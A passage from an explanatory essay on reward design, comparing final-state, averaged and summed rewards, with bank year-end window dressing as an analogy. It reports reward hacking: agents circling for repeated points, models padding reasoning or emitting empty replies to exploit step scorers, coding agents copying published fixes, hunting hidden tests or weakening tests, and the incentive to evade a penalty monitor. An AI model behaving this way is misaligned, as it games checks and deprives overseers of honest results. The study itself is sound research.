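lim (1/T) × [r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T] as T → ∞

With a time average, repairing scores higher than repeated patching for any penalty c above zero. The repair incurs the penalty once, so its effect on the average vanishes, while patching incurs it every k steps, which lowers the average by c/k.

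The drawback is that any other finite stretch of time also has no effect on the long-run average, so repairing the service now scores the same as repairing it after a million steps of downtime. Dewanto and Gallagher call the criterion underselective because it gives the same score to policies that differ only in states the agent eventually leaves for good. If every episode ends and the agent earns nothing afterwards, the long-run average is zero for all policies. A discount factor close enough to 1 avoids this problem, but how close it must be depends on the environment and is hard to determine.

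*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues for using average reward in tasks that truly continue. A learner with limited capacity can't act perfectly in every state, so the designer has to decide which states matter most. If the designer weights states by how often the agent visits them, maximising discounted value is the same as maximising average reward, whatever the discount factor.

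To learn from an average, an agent typically keeps a running estimate of its reward per step and subtracts it from each reward, so that it learns whether a step was better or worse than usual. *Reward Centering* (2024) also studies this subtraction in discounted methods, where it matters because a constant reward of 100 per step adds 100/(1 − γ) to every value. With γ = 0.99, that adds 10,000, which can swamp the differences in value that matter. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), adding 100 to every reward or subtracting 100 from it had no noticeable effect on learners that subtracted the average, but a very large effect on those that didn't.

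A constant bonus raises every policy's average reward equally, so it can't encourage a robot to stay upright when falling only leads to a reset. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) therefore removes the constant bonus from several walking tasks and penalizes each reset, by 100 for one two-legged walker and 50 for a humanoid. Its continuing learner performed about as well as the usual episodic one.

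Experiments also suggest that average-reward agents last longer. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) trained simulated humanoids to run using average-reward and discounted versions of the same algorithm. In trials of up to 10,000 steps, the average-reward agent finished without falling for all ten random seeds. The discounted agent ran faster at first, but its median trial lasted 452.5 steps. *EVAL* (2025) trained an average-reward agent to balance a pole on a cart and reports that it can continue for at least 10 billion steps. Both studies compare averages with discounted sums of rewards along the path, so they support planning beyond the training episode but don't test whether averages deter a trick aimed at a final check.

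### What ordinary rewards cannot express

Some of these scoring rules depend on information that the current state may not contain. An ordinary, or Markov, reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. A fixed-length average fits this form, since the designer can give a reward of g(s_t)/T at each step. A hold requirement fits only if the state includes a count of consecutive healthy steps, because a service that is healthy now may be one step from passing or thirty.

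*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method. The designer adds a short summary of past rewards to the state, then rewards the agent at each step with the change in the overall score. If the score is the worst reward so far, the summary is the running minimum. If the score is a mean over episodes of varying length, the summary is the sum so far and the number of steps.

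They show why the agent needs this summary with a two-step task scored on the lower of the two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1, with equal probability. For the second, the agent can take a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise, or choose a safer action. After a first reward of 1, the gamble has an expected score of 0.7 and is worth taking. After −1, the score can't improve, and the gamble might lower it. An agent that doesn't remember the first reward can't choose correctly.

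The recipe also worked when Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft without going too fast. They penalised some agents for their highest speed and others for the sum of their squared speeds. Those penalised for their highest speed consistently found a better compromise between keeping their top speed low and doing the rest of the task well.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state is only the agent's position. The reason is easier to see in a task with two states and two actions, where the agent should use each action in exactly one state. If both ways of doing this are optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is also optimal,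 which the task forbids. Adding the agent's previous action to the state would solve the problem on the grid. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given finite environment or proves that none exists.

A similar limit applies to pass marks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a reward can rank all policies correctly, rather than only make the right one optimal. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. They prove that no Markov reward can rank policies by whether their expected return reaches a threshold, unless every policy reaches it or none does. They also show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories the same way can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. A designer therefore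 can't use a Markov reward to make an agent cautious by valuing large gains in return less.

Skalse and Abate's third class of tasks concerns what could happen, as in the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. This class comes closest to what makes a repair better than a patch, because a repair should be able to survive a restart even if nobody restarts the service during the episode. For any one known environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward that captures such a requirement, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does so in all environments. In practice, it may be easier to restart the service and check whether it still works.

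Memory removes many of the other limits, but adding the whole history to the state makes the number of possible states grow exponentially with the history's length. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that a designer who combines several objectives with different discount factors needs to add only one number per objective. When nobody knows in advance what the agent should remember, the agent may be able to learn what to remember from experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes algorithms that infer a small state machine from past episodes and add its current state to the agent's input.

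### Evidence from training

The conditions in this section come from calculations, and no published experiment appears to test them directly. Such an experiment would train the same agent once on its final score and once on its average score over the episode, with a last-moment trick available both times.

*Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) made a similar comparison. It trained controllers to reduce the drag on a blunt object, calculating the reward either at one instant in each control step or as an average over that step. Both methods worked about equally well. But the controllers received many such rewards in every episode, so both methods scored them throughout the episode, not just at the end.

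The best evidence on timing concerns a delayed check. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. A larger language model played the customer and rated the chatbot. It rated one version at the end of the conversation and the other after learning the simulated outcome of the purchase. False claims that a product met the customer's needs could raise the earlier rating, much as a patch raises the health of the service at step 100, but could not change the simulated outcome of a given purchase.

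The team then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who bought or declined products in a simulated shop. The "true utility" in the table is −1 for a purchase that doesn't meet the buyer's requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
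|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Moving the check made a large difference here, even without scoring the path, because the relevant outcome was known soon after the purchase and the simulation could supply it. Neither kind of rating would have reflected a defect that appeared a year later.

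## What do banks' year-end accounts show about averaging?

Banking offers some evidence on how people and firms respond to a final score and to an average. Regulators measure the largest banks mainly on the last day of the financial year, and a bank that looks smaller on that day may need less capital. Many banks shrink shortly before that date and grow again afterwards, which regulators call window dressing. These banks want a lower score rather than a higher one, but the incentive is otherwise the same as in the service example.

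### A score taken on one day

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, decided that banks whose failure would do the most damage should hold more capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Committee calls these banks global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs.

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) explains how the Basel Committee identifies global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The Committee uses 13 measures of a bank's activity, such as its size and its cross-border lending. For each one, it calculates the bank's share of the total for the world's largest banks. It then takes a weighted average of these shares to give the bank a score in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

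A bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier assets more weight. The requirement rises in steps, to 1.5 per cent at a score of 230, 2 per cent at 330, 2.5 per cent at 430 and 3.5 per cent at 530. A bank with €500 billion in risk-weighted assets would therefore need another €2.5 billion of capital if its score went from 229 to 230. A small reduction in the score can save a bank from having to hold a lot of extra capital, but only if it takes the bank below a threshold.

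*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) describes an earlier version with 12 measures. Ten of them, carrying about 87 per cent of the weight, used values from the last day of the year. The other two, payments and the underwriting of new shares and bonds, were totals for the whole year, so a bank that shrank for a few days would hardly have changed them.

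### Does the rule cause the dip?

Bank activity falls at year-end partly because clients trade less over the holidays and some taxes and levies depend on year-end accounts. Naylor and colleagues used the thresholds to separate out the effect of the G-SIB rule. Their confidential quarterly data covered 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, including years before and after the extra capital requirements began to take effect in 2016.

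They mainly studied over-the-counter derivatives, contracts such as interest-rate swaps that two parties agree directly instead of trading on an exchange. The 70 banks held about 97 per cent of the world total, measured by notional amount, the sum on which the payments under a contract are based. For each bank and year, Naylor and colleagues measured the dip as

[(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] / [½ × (Q3 + Q1)]

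where Q3 and Q4 are the amounts at the end of the third and fourth quarters, and Q1 is the amount at the end of the next quarter.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over the same period. The first group was the 15 banks usually within 40 basis points below a threshold, and the second was the remaining 55. Before 2016, the average dip was about 5 per cent in both groups. By 2019 it had risen above 20 per cent in the first group but had hardly changed in the second. After adjusting for size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the rule added 8 percentage points to the dip among banks just below a threshold. They attribute around €30 trillion of the year-end contraction in these derivatives to the rule, about half of the total.

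That amount may be too high. Read literally, the formula gives 20 per cent for a bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100, which is twice the actual fall. Naylor and colleagues also tried three measures without this doubling, which gave effects of 6 to 8 percentage points. For the €351 trillion that the 15 banks held, that is €21 trillion to €28 trillion, or 3.3 to 4.4 per cent of the world total. Their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), gives a consistent range of 3 to 5 per cent. The estimate of about half should be less affected, because doubling would inflate the total dip as well.

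The result also depends on which banks count as close to a threshold. The estimated effect is 12 points for banks up to 30 basis points below. For banks within 25 basis points on either side, it is 4 points and no longer statistically significant, and for banks between 20 basis points below and 15 above, it is zero. Naylor and colleagues explain this by arguing that a bank just above a threshold gains less from a dip, because supervisors can use their judgement to move it back up. This is plausible, but they chose their main range after seeing where the large dips were in the data.

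They found a similar pattern for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities, but the evidence was weaker, with an estimated effect of 13 points that was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Quarterly data may be too coarse for such short loans. Naylor and colleagues cite a study by Bassi and colleagues that used daily transactions from six G-SIBs. In the last four days of the year, the three banks close to a threshold cut the repos that would appear on their year-end balance sheets but kept up those that would not. The other three banks cut neither kind. The sample is very small, but a general holiday slowdown would not easily explain the pattern.

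### How much does the dip change?

Garcia and colleagues estimated what EU banks' scores would have been at other times of year. They matched the ten year-end measures to quarterly supervisory data on 166 banks, from the end of 2014 to early 2020. G-SIBs lowered their scores at year-end by nearly 20 basis points on average, and some lowered theirs by more than 70.

Without these dips, up to 13 banks would have faced tighter requirements in at least one year. Three would have joined the list of G-SIBs, and ten would have moved up a step. Garcia and colleagues estimate the capital relief for the 13 banks at more than €31 billion a year.

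This comparison measures the effects of the dips but doesn't isolate their cause. Some of the contraction may come from customers or other rules, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge. They also had to make assumptions about banks outside the EU, because each score is relative and no bank's share would change if every bank shrank by the same proportion. But banks also shrink at the end of other quarters, so a comparison between quarter-ends probably misses part of the dip.

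### What happens when regulators use averages?

The best evidence on averaging comes from a different rule, the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. EU banks could calculate the ratio from their positions on the last day of the quarter, while banks in some other jurisdictions had to average their daily positions. Naylor and colleagues describe a study by Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren, which found that the EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others.

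Bassi and colleagues estimate that EU banks' repo volumes fall by about 12.5 per cent in the few days before quarter-end. This figure measures the dip under end-of-quarter reporting, so it doesn't show how much of the dip averaging would remove. EU banks may also differ from other banks in ways unrelated to reporting, which could distort the comparison between jurisdictions.

A before-and-after comparison partly avoids this problem. Garcia and colleagues cite work by Allen and Saunders on US banks in the late 1970s and the 1980s, which found that banks under tighter regulatory constraints were more likely to shrink around reporting dates. When regulators began using quarterly averages more, much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that averaging deters window dressing, though it is several decades old.

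The frequency of the readings matters too. Suppose a bank can shrink by 20 per cent for five working days at a time, and a year has 250 working days:

| What counts | Fall in the measure from one dip at year-end | Fall from a dip at every quarter-end | Days of shrinking needed for the full 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last day of the year | 20% | 20% | 5 |
| The average of four quarter-ends | 5% | 20% | 20 |
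| The average of twelve month-ends | 1.7% | 6.7% | 60 |
| The average of all working days | 0.4% | 1.6% | 250 |

Only the daily average corresponds to the time-averaged reward and its condition mk/T > c. An average of a few announced dates is a series of final checks, and a bank can prepare for each one. Even a daily average keeps the thresholds, so a bank whose average is slightly above one near the end of the year still has a reason to shrink.

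### The dispute over daily averages

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year. Its *Global systemically important banks* (2024) calls window dressing "unacceptable" because it undermines the purpose of the standards and may disrupt markets. According to Retail Banker International's *big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the Committee asked for views on quarter-end, month-end and daily averages, and preferred daily ones.

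Three associations that represent banks and other financial firms objected to daily and monthly averages. GFMA, IIF and ISDA's *Consultation response* argues that these would require large investments in reporting systems, especially for groups with subsidiaries in many countries. Banks would also have less time to check each figure and might have to use approximations, which could make the data less reliable. The associations recommend averaging the four quarter-ends, which banks can already report. This would make window dressing more expensive, since a bank would have to do it four times for the full effect. But EU banks already cut their repos at quarter-end, so their average would include several values that are too low.

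The associations also dispute the evidence. They are right that the repo result is statistically weak, as Naylor and colleagues acknowledge. They also object that the derivatives model explains little of the variation between banks and years, about 13 per cent in its main version. Other things therefore strongly affect the size of the dips, but this doesn't by itself make the estimated effect of the rule wrong.

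Another objection is that compression, in which banks cancel contracts that largely offset each other, could explain the difference between the two groups. Compression lowers the notional amount without much change in risk, but banks do it throughout the year. It could explain the difference only if it became more concentrated at year-end after 2016, mainly among banks just below a threshold. Even then, a bank might be timing its compression for December to lower its score, which would be window dressing.

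The associations calculate that a bank would have to cut its derivatives by €916 billion to lower its score by one basis point. The 15 banks just below a threshold held an average of about €19 trillion in derivatives, so a 10 per cent cut would lower the score by only about two basis points through that measure. This is a good reason to doubt that derivatives alone move many banks across a threshold. But derivatives also enter several other measures, and banks can shrink other items at the same time. Garcia and colleagues' estimate of nearly 20 basis points covers all ten year-end measures.

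The Basel Committee (2026) nevertheless published final amendments against window dressing on 16 October, along with a separate consultation on the wider G-SIB method. The 2024 proposal had called for a transition from January 2026 and full application from January 2027, which the associations considered too early. The Basel Committee (2025) still used values from the end of the 2024 financial year in its 2025 assessment, so it is too soon to measure the reform's effect on year-end dips.

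US banks must also follow the Federal Reserve's version of the rule, which is usually stricter. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Fed was preparing to finalise its revised framework.

### Banks and trained agents

Banks know the reporting date well in advance, so their behaviour is more relevant to agents that can tell when an episode will end than to agents that have to guess.

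Banks also give up profitable business when they adjust, and they may annoy clients. They lose more if the dip lasts longer. Averaging could therefore deter banks quite well but still fail to deter an agent whose trick sacrifices almost no reward.

Banks and reinforcement learning agents also learn differently. A bank's staff can read the rule, work out that a dip would help, and plan one before the first measurement. In Naylor and colleagues' data, the gap between the two groups begins to open around 2015, a year before the capital requirements took effect, though it is not statistically significant until 2017. Reinforcement learning works through small changes to a neural network, called gradient updates. The agent doesn't need to understand the rule, but it usually has to try the trick before training can reinforce it. It may then get thousands of attempts, while a bank gets one G-SIB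 score a year.

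## Which exploits do rewards summed along the path invite?

Summing rewards along the path makes a brief exploit less valuable, but gives the agent a reason to repeat it. The agent can raise its return by collecting the same reward repeatedly, by lengthening or shortening the episode, or by filling it with steps that score well but achieve nothing. It can do any of this without knowing when the episode will end.

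### Collecting the same reward again

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it moved in a large circle, timing its turns to hit them each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than human players' and higher than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

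In an episode of fixed length, averaging the points over time would not have changed the incentive to circle. Rewarding the boat only for crossing the finish line would have removed that incentive, but an untrained agent would have learned nothing until it happened to complete the course. Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as reward shaping that is not potential-based, so the boat keeps them when it returns to where it was. A potential that measured distance along the course would have given frequent feedback and added up to zero over every circle.

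A bicycle agent went round in circles for a similar reason. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained it to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it earned reward on every lap as it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

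Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to a line of states leading to a goal. Every move before the last has a penalty of 1, and the move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal:

| Extra reward | Move forward | Move back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
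| 3 for moving forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 for moving forward, −3 for moving back | 2 | −4 | −2 |

In the middle row, an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip, so without discounting it will eventually collect more than by going to the goal. Discounting can hide this fault. If the agent starts four moves from the goal and γ = 0.99, going to the goal is worth about 103 and going back and forth forever is worth about 51. With γ = 0.999, going to the goal is worth about 106 and going back and forth about 501.

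The shaping reward in the last row is potential-based, so round trips lose as much as they did before shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping faults to rewards that were not potential-based. For the bicycle, potential-based shaping is also better than rewarding only arrival, which would have stopped the circling but given the agent no reward until it had learned to balance and steer.

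### Making the episode longer or shorter

Summing rewards along the path can encourage an agent to prolong an episode if every step earns a positive reward, or to end it early if every step earns a negative one. Designers sometimes want these incentives. For example, Hopper's bonus for staying upright discourages falling, and a penalty for each step encourages an agent to finish quickly. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that a popular kind of imitation learning creates these incentives whether or not they suit the task.

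In this kind of learning, the designer supplies recordings of an expert instead of a reward. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more when its actions look more like the expert's. If D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, there are three common ways to turn it into a reward:

| Reward at each step | Sign | Incentive |
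|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Prolong the episode |
| log D | Never positive | End the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Positive when D is above one half | End the episode, at least early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the agent |

In each case the agent implicitly earns 0 once the episode is over.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first row with a three-state example. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible classifier gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. With base-10 logarithms, these moves earn 0.30, 0.48 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour has a return of 1.06, so the agent earns more by taking the detour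 than by copying the expert.

To show how strong this bias can be, Kostrikov and colleagues removed the imitation. They fixed D at 0.5, so a simulated Hopper robot earned the same positive reward at every step, whatever it did. It still learned, without any of the expert's data, to score around 1,000 on the task's usual measure, about a third of the expert's score. This was better than behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the expert's recorded actions. A good score on such a task may therefore be due in large part to the sign of the reward.

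The same reward failed when speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. With the never-negative reward and 600 human demonstrations, the arm completely failed to learn the demonstrated tasks. A corrected version learned quickly.

To correct this, Kostrikov and colleagues add a state that the agent enters when it finishes and never leaves, and the classifier learns a reward for that state too. In the three-state example, suppose the agent receives 0.30 for each step in this added state and the other rewards stay the same. The expert's route reaches it two steps sooner, which is worth 0.59, about twice what the detour gains.

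A final-state reward for touching the right block would also have removed the incentive to delay. Kostrikov and colleagues evaluated the arm with this kind of success test. But someone has to write such a test for every task, and people often use imitation learning to avoid that work. Without discounting, the arm would also earn no more reward for finishing quickly.

### Planning without solving

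Language models can exploit summed rewards when another model, called a process reward model, scores each step of their reasoning. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human judgements of steps in mathematical solutions, then used its scores to train Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems. When they summed the scores in the usual way, training collapsed at the 25th update. The model learned to describe how it would think about a problem without solving it.

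A made-up solution shows why. It has two planning steps, a correct calculation, a mistake and a conclusion that follows from the mistake. The right-hand columns give the value that training assigns to each step, without discounting:

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| More planning | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Correct calculation | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
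| Mistake | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Conclusion | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Training compares these values with those from other attempts, but their signs show the general direction of the update. The sum encourages planning and discourages every later step, including the correct calculation.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the value of step t is

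G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the mistake now gets −0.7, and the conclusion gets 0 because it can't change the lowest score. In practice they use a smoother version. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/0.1) and adds up the results as usual. In this example, the mistake gets about 98 per cent of the weight.

Using the minimum also stops extra steps from raising the score. Ten planning steps at 0.9 each sum to 9, while two such steps followed by three sound calculations at 0.5 each sum to 3.3. Under the minimum, these solutions score 0.9 and 0.5. The gap is much smaller, but planning alone still scores higher because the minimum doesn't correct a scorer that rates empty steps too highly.

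Cheng and colleagues tested their method on three models. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, in per cent:

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| Correct final answer | 48.3 | 43.8 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

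With the sum, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy had fallen to around 30 per cent by update 80, even when the reward included some final answers. With the minimum, step scores worked about as well as final answers and needed about 30 per cent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. Combining step scores with final answers worked best, although for Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost all of the lead came from one test, AMC23. On the other four tests, the model averaged between 45 and 46 per cent with each of the three rewards.

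These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out what happened later in training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on step scores alone, its step scores rose from update 270 onward while its answers got sharply worse. Every run that left final answers out of the reward eventually had this problem. The models had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads a solution from left to right, with no information about whether more text follows, so it gave these replies high scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, presents the minimum as a way to suppress reward hacking, but using the minimum only delayed the hacking in these runs.

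A reward for the final answer gives no credit for a plan without a solution or for a birthday greeting. But it requires problems with known answers, and in these experiments it took about three times as many updates. It can also miss faults in the path. In one run that combined both kinds of reward, the answer check began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions as correct. The model learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five updates.

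### Other ways of scoring steps

Later studies found similar failures with other scorers. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone. With two established kinds of scorer, accuracy first improved and then collapsed. It remained stable with the paper's own method, which scores each step by how much it changes the estimated usefulness of the solution so far and therefore gives no reward to a step that leaves that estimate unchanged.

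Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, also reward changes, using potential-based shaping. Their scorer estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step is

r_t = log(1 − h(t))

These rewards sum to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the final answer is correct. If three steps have a 90, 80 and 95 per cent chance of being sound, that probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68 per cent. An extra planning step cannot raise the total, because the logarithm of a probability is never above 0. The agent gets feedback at every step, but the total is an estimate of the final outcome, so the method is safe only if the estimate is accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that the method resisted reward hacking better than earlier scorers and performed about as well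 as training on known answers.

The minimum has also been used to train the scorers themselves. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a scorer from data that records only whether each complete solution was right, by assuming that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The scorer outperformed others trained on the same kind of data. This supports using the minimum to judge solutions, but that is a less demanding test than using it to reward a model that learns to exploit the judge.

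Dividing by the number of steps creates other problems. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that gave 40 per cent of the weight to the share of steps that a scorer judged correct and 60 per cent to its verdict on the whole solution. A solution with one wrong step in four earns 0.30 from the first part. If the model adds sixteen trivial but correct steps, it earns 0.38. Models trained this way did inflate the number of steps. When another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, models wrote their solutions as a single step. Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions shrink to one step when the baseline they subtracted from each score penalised solutions with more steps.

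Rahman and colleagues got their best result by basing the reward only on the scorer's overall verdict. The scorer examined every step and explained its judgements, but the model received a single 0 or 1 for the whole solution, subject to a format check. Average accuracy on six tests was 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for a reward based on known answers. This path-based reward is given once per episode, so the model can't increase it by adding or merging steps unless that changes the verdict.

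Rewards that count items can be exploited outside mathematics too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for covering the points that people had made. The model learned to produce far too many critiques. A stricter measure of similarity worked for longer, but eventually the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Instructing the judge to check for repetition first fixed this.

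*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with an outcome reward for the result and a process reward for good working habits, such as visual inspection and reflection. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped without committing to a final result. From update 30, its process reward rose and its outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. This schedule gives the agent detailed feedback while it learns the basics and removes the incentive before it learns to exploit it. The resulting agent averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as an agent trained only on outcomes (0.559), and reflected more often than one trained with a fixed weight.

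### Judging one state at a time

Many of these errors begin with a reward that looks reasonable for any single step. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning write rewards for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants chose one reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

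Fifty-three per cent of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task for at least some positions of the food and water. Most had ranked the four combinations from best to worst, and 83 per cent said something to that effect. Only 30 per cent mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards.

One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
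| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The ranking is sensible, since being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst. But the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has about a 39 per cent chance of getting there without becoming thirsty. When it does, it earns 2.7 on the way, about 10 while it eats, and −9 on the thirsty walk back. The trip earns about 3.7 in 28 steps, while drinking for the same number of steps would have earned 8.4.

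Testing a reward doesn't reliably expose such errors, because the result also depends on how the agent learns. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents for 2,000 episodes with one fixed reward. The agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

A final-state reward would have been a poor remedy, because an agent scored only on its hunger at step 200 has no reason to eat before then. Participants could have used the task's own measure, a path-based reward of 1 for every step without hunger. All the available algorithms could learn from it, and the agent can keep collecting it only by eating repeatedly, as the designer wants. Even so, 97 per cent of the participants added rewards of their own.

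## Does penalising bad conduct work for language-model agents?

When process rewards are summed, an agent can sometimes raise its return by repeating the rewarded behaviour. A penalty for bad conduct does not create this incentive, because repeating the conduct only lowers the return. Some designers of coding agents therefore keep a final-state reward for the finished program and subtract a penalty when a monitor (a program or model that examines the run) detects forbidden behaviour. The total reward then depends on the trajectory as well as the final state. The agent can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses.

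### Why tests cannot tell how the agent got its answer

Many training tasks for coding agents come from bugs with published fixes. The designer restores the software to its state before the fix, asks the agent to repair it, and runs tests on the files the agent leaves behind. An agent that copies the published fix can leave the same files as one that worked out the repair itself. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that the tests can check whether a patch works but not whether the agent produced it legitimately.

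Watching the result for longer, as *Incident-Arena* does with server repairs, would not reveal that an agent copied a fix, because a copied fix works and lasts. Training then reinforces searching for answers, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed. An agent may also weaken the tests, which can let faulty code pass.

Copying is common when the environment allows it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real bugs, and found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved rather than derived the fix in 63 per cent of its successful solutions. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Vaughan (2026) reports that when researchers removed leaked information and blocked the network, GLM-5.2's score fell from 78.8 to 57.3 per cent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by less than one point.

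GLM-5.2 had already behaved this way in training. It downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden tests more often than its predecessor did, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Its developer added a rule-based filter, followed by a language-model judge, but the 21-point drop suggests that these measures did not eliminate the behaviour.

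### How large must the penalty be?

In the failing-service example, a patch at step 96 earns 0.95 under a final-state reward and a real repair earns 0.7. Suppose a monitor flags the patch with probability q, wrongly flags the repair with probability f, and subtracts P each time. The repair then earns more if

(q − f) × P > 0.25

With q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a penalty of 0.5 is enough. But if the agent finds a kind of patch that the monitor catches only half the time, the left side falls to 0.225 and patching again earns more than repairing. Raising P to 1 makes the repair the better choice, but it also gives the agent more reason to escape detection, because it doubles what the agent would gain by reducing q further.

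### The Qwen Team's monitor

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, first used an automated reviewer to look for suspicious behaviour in training runs. It had already removed later changes from the software's recorded history and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 59.99 per cent of runs passed the tests. The table shows the pass rate among runs with each behaviour:

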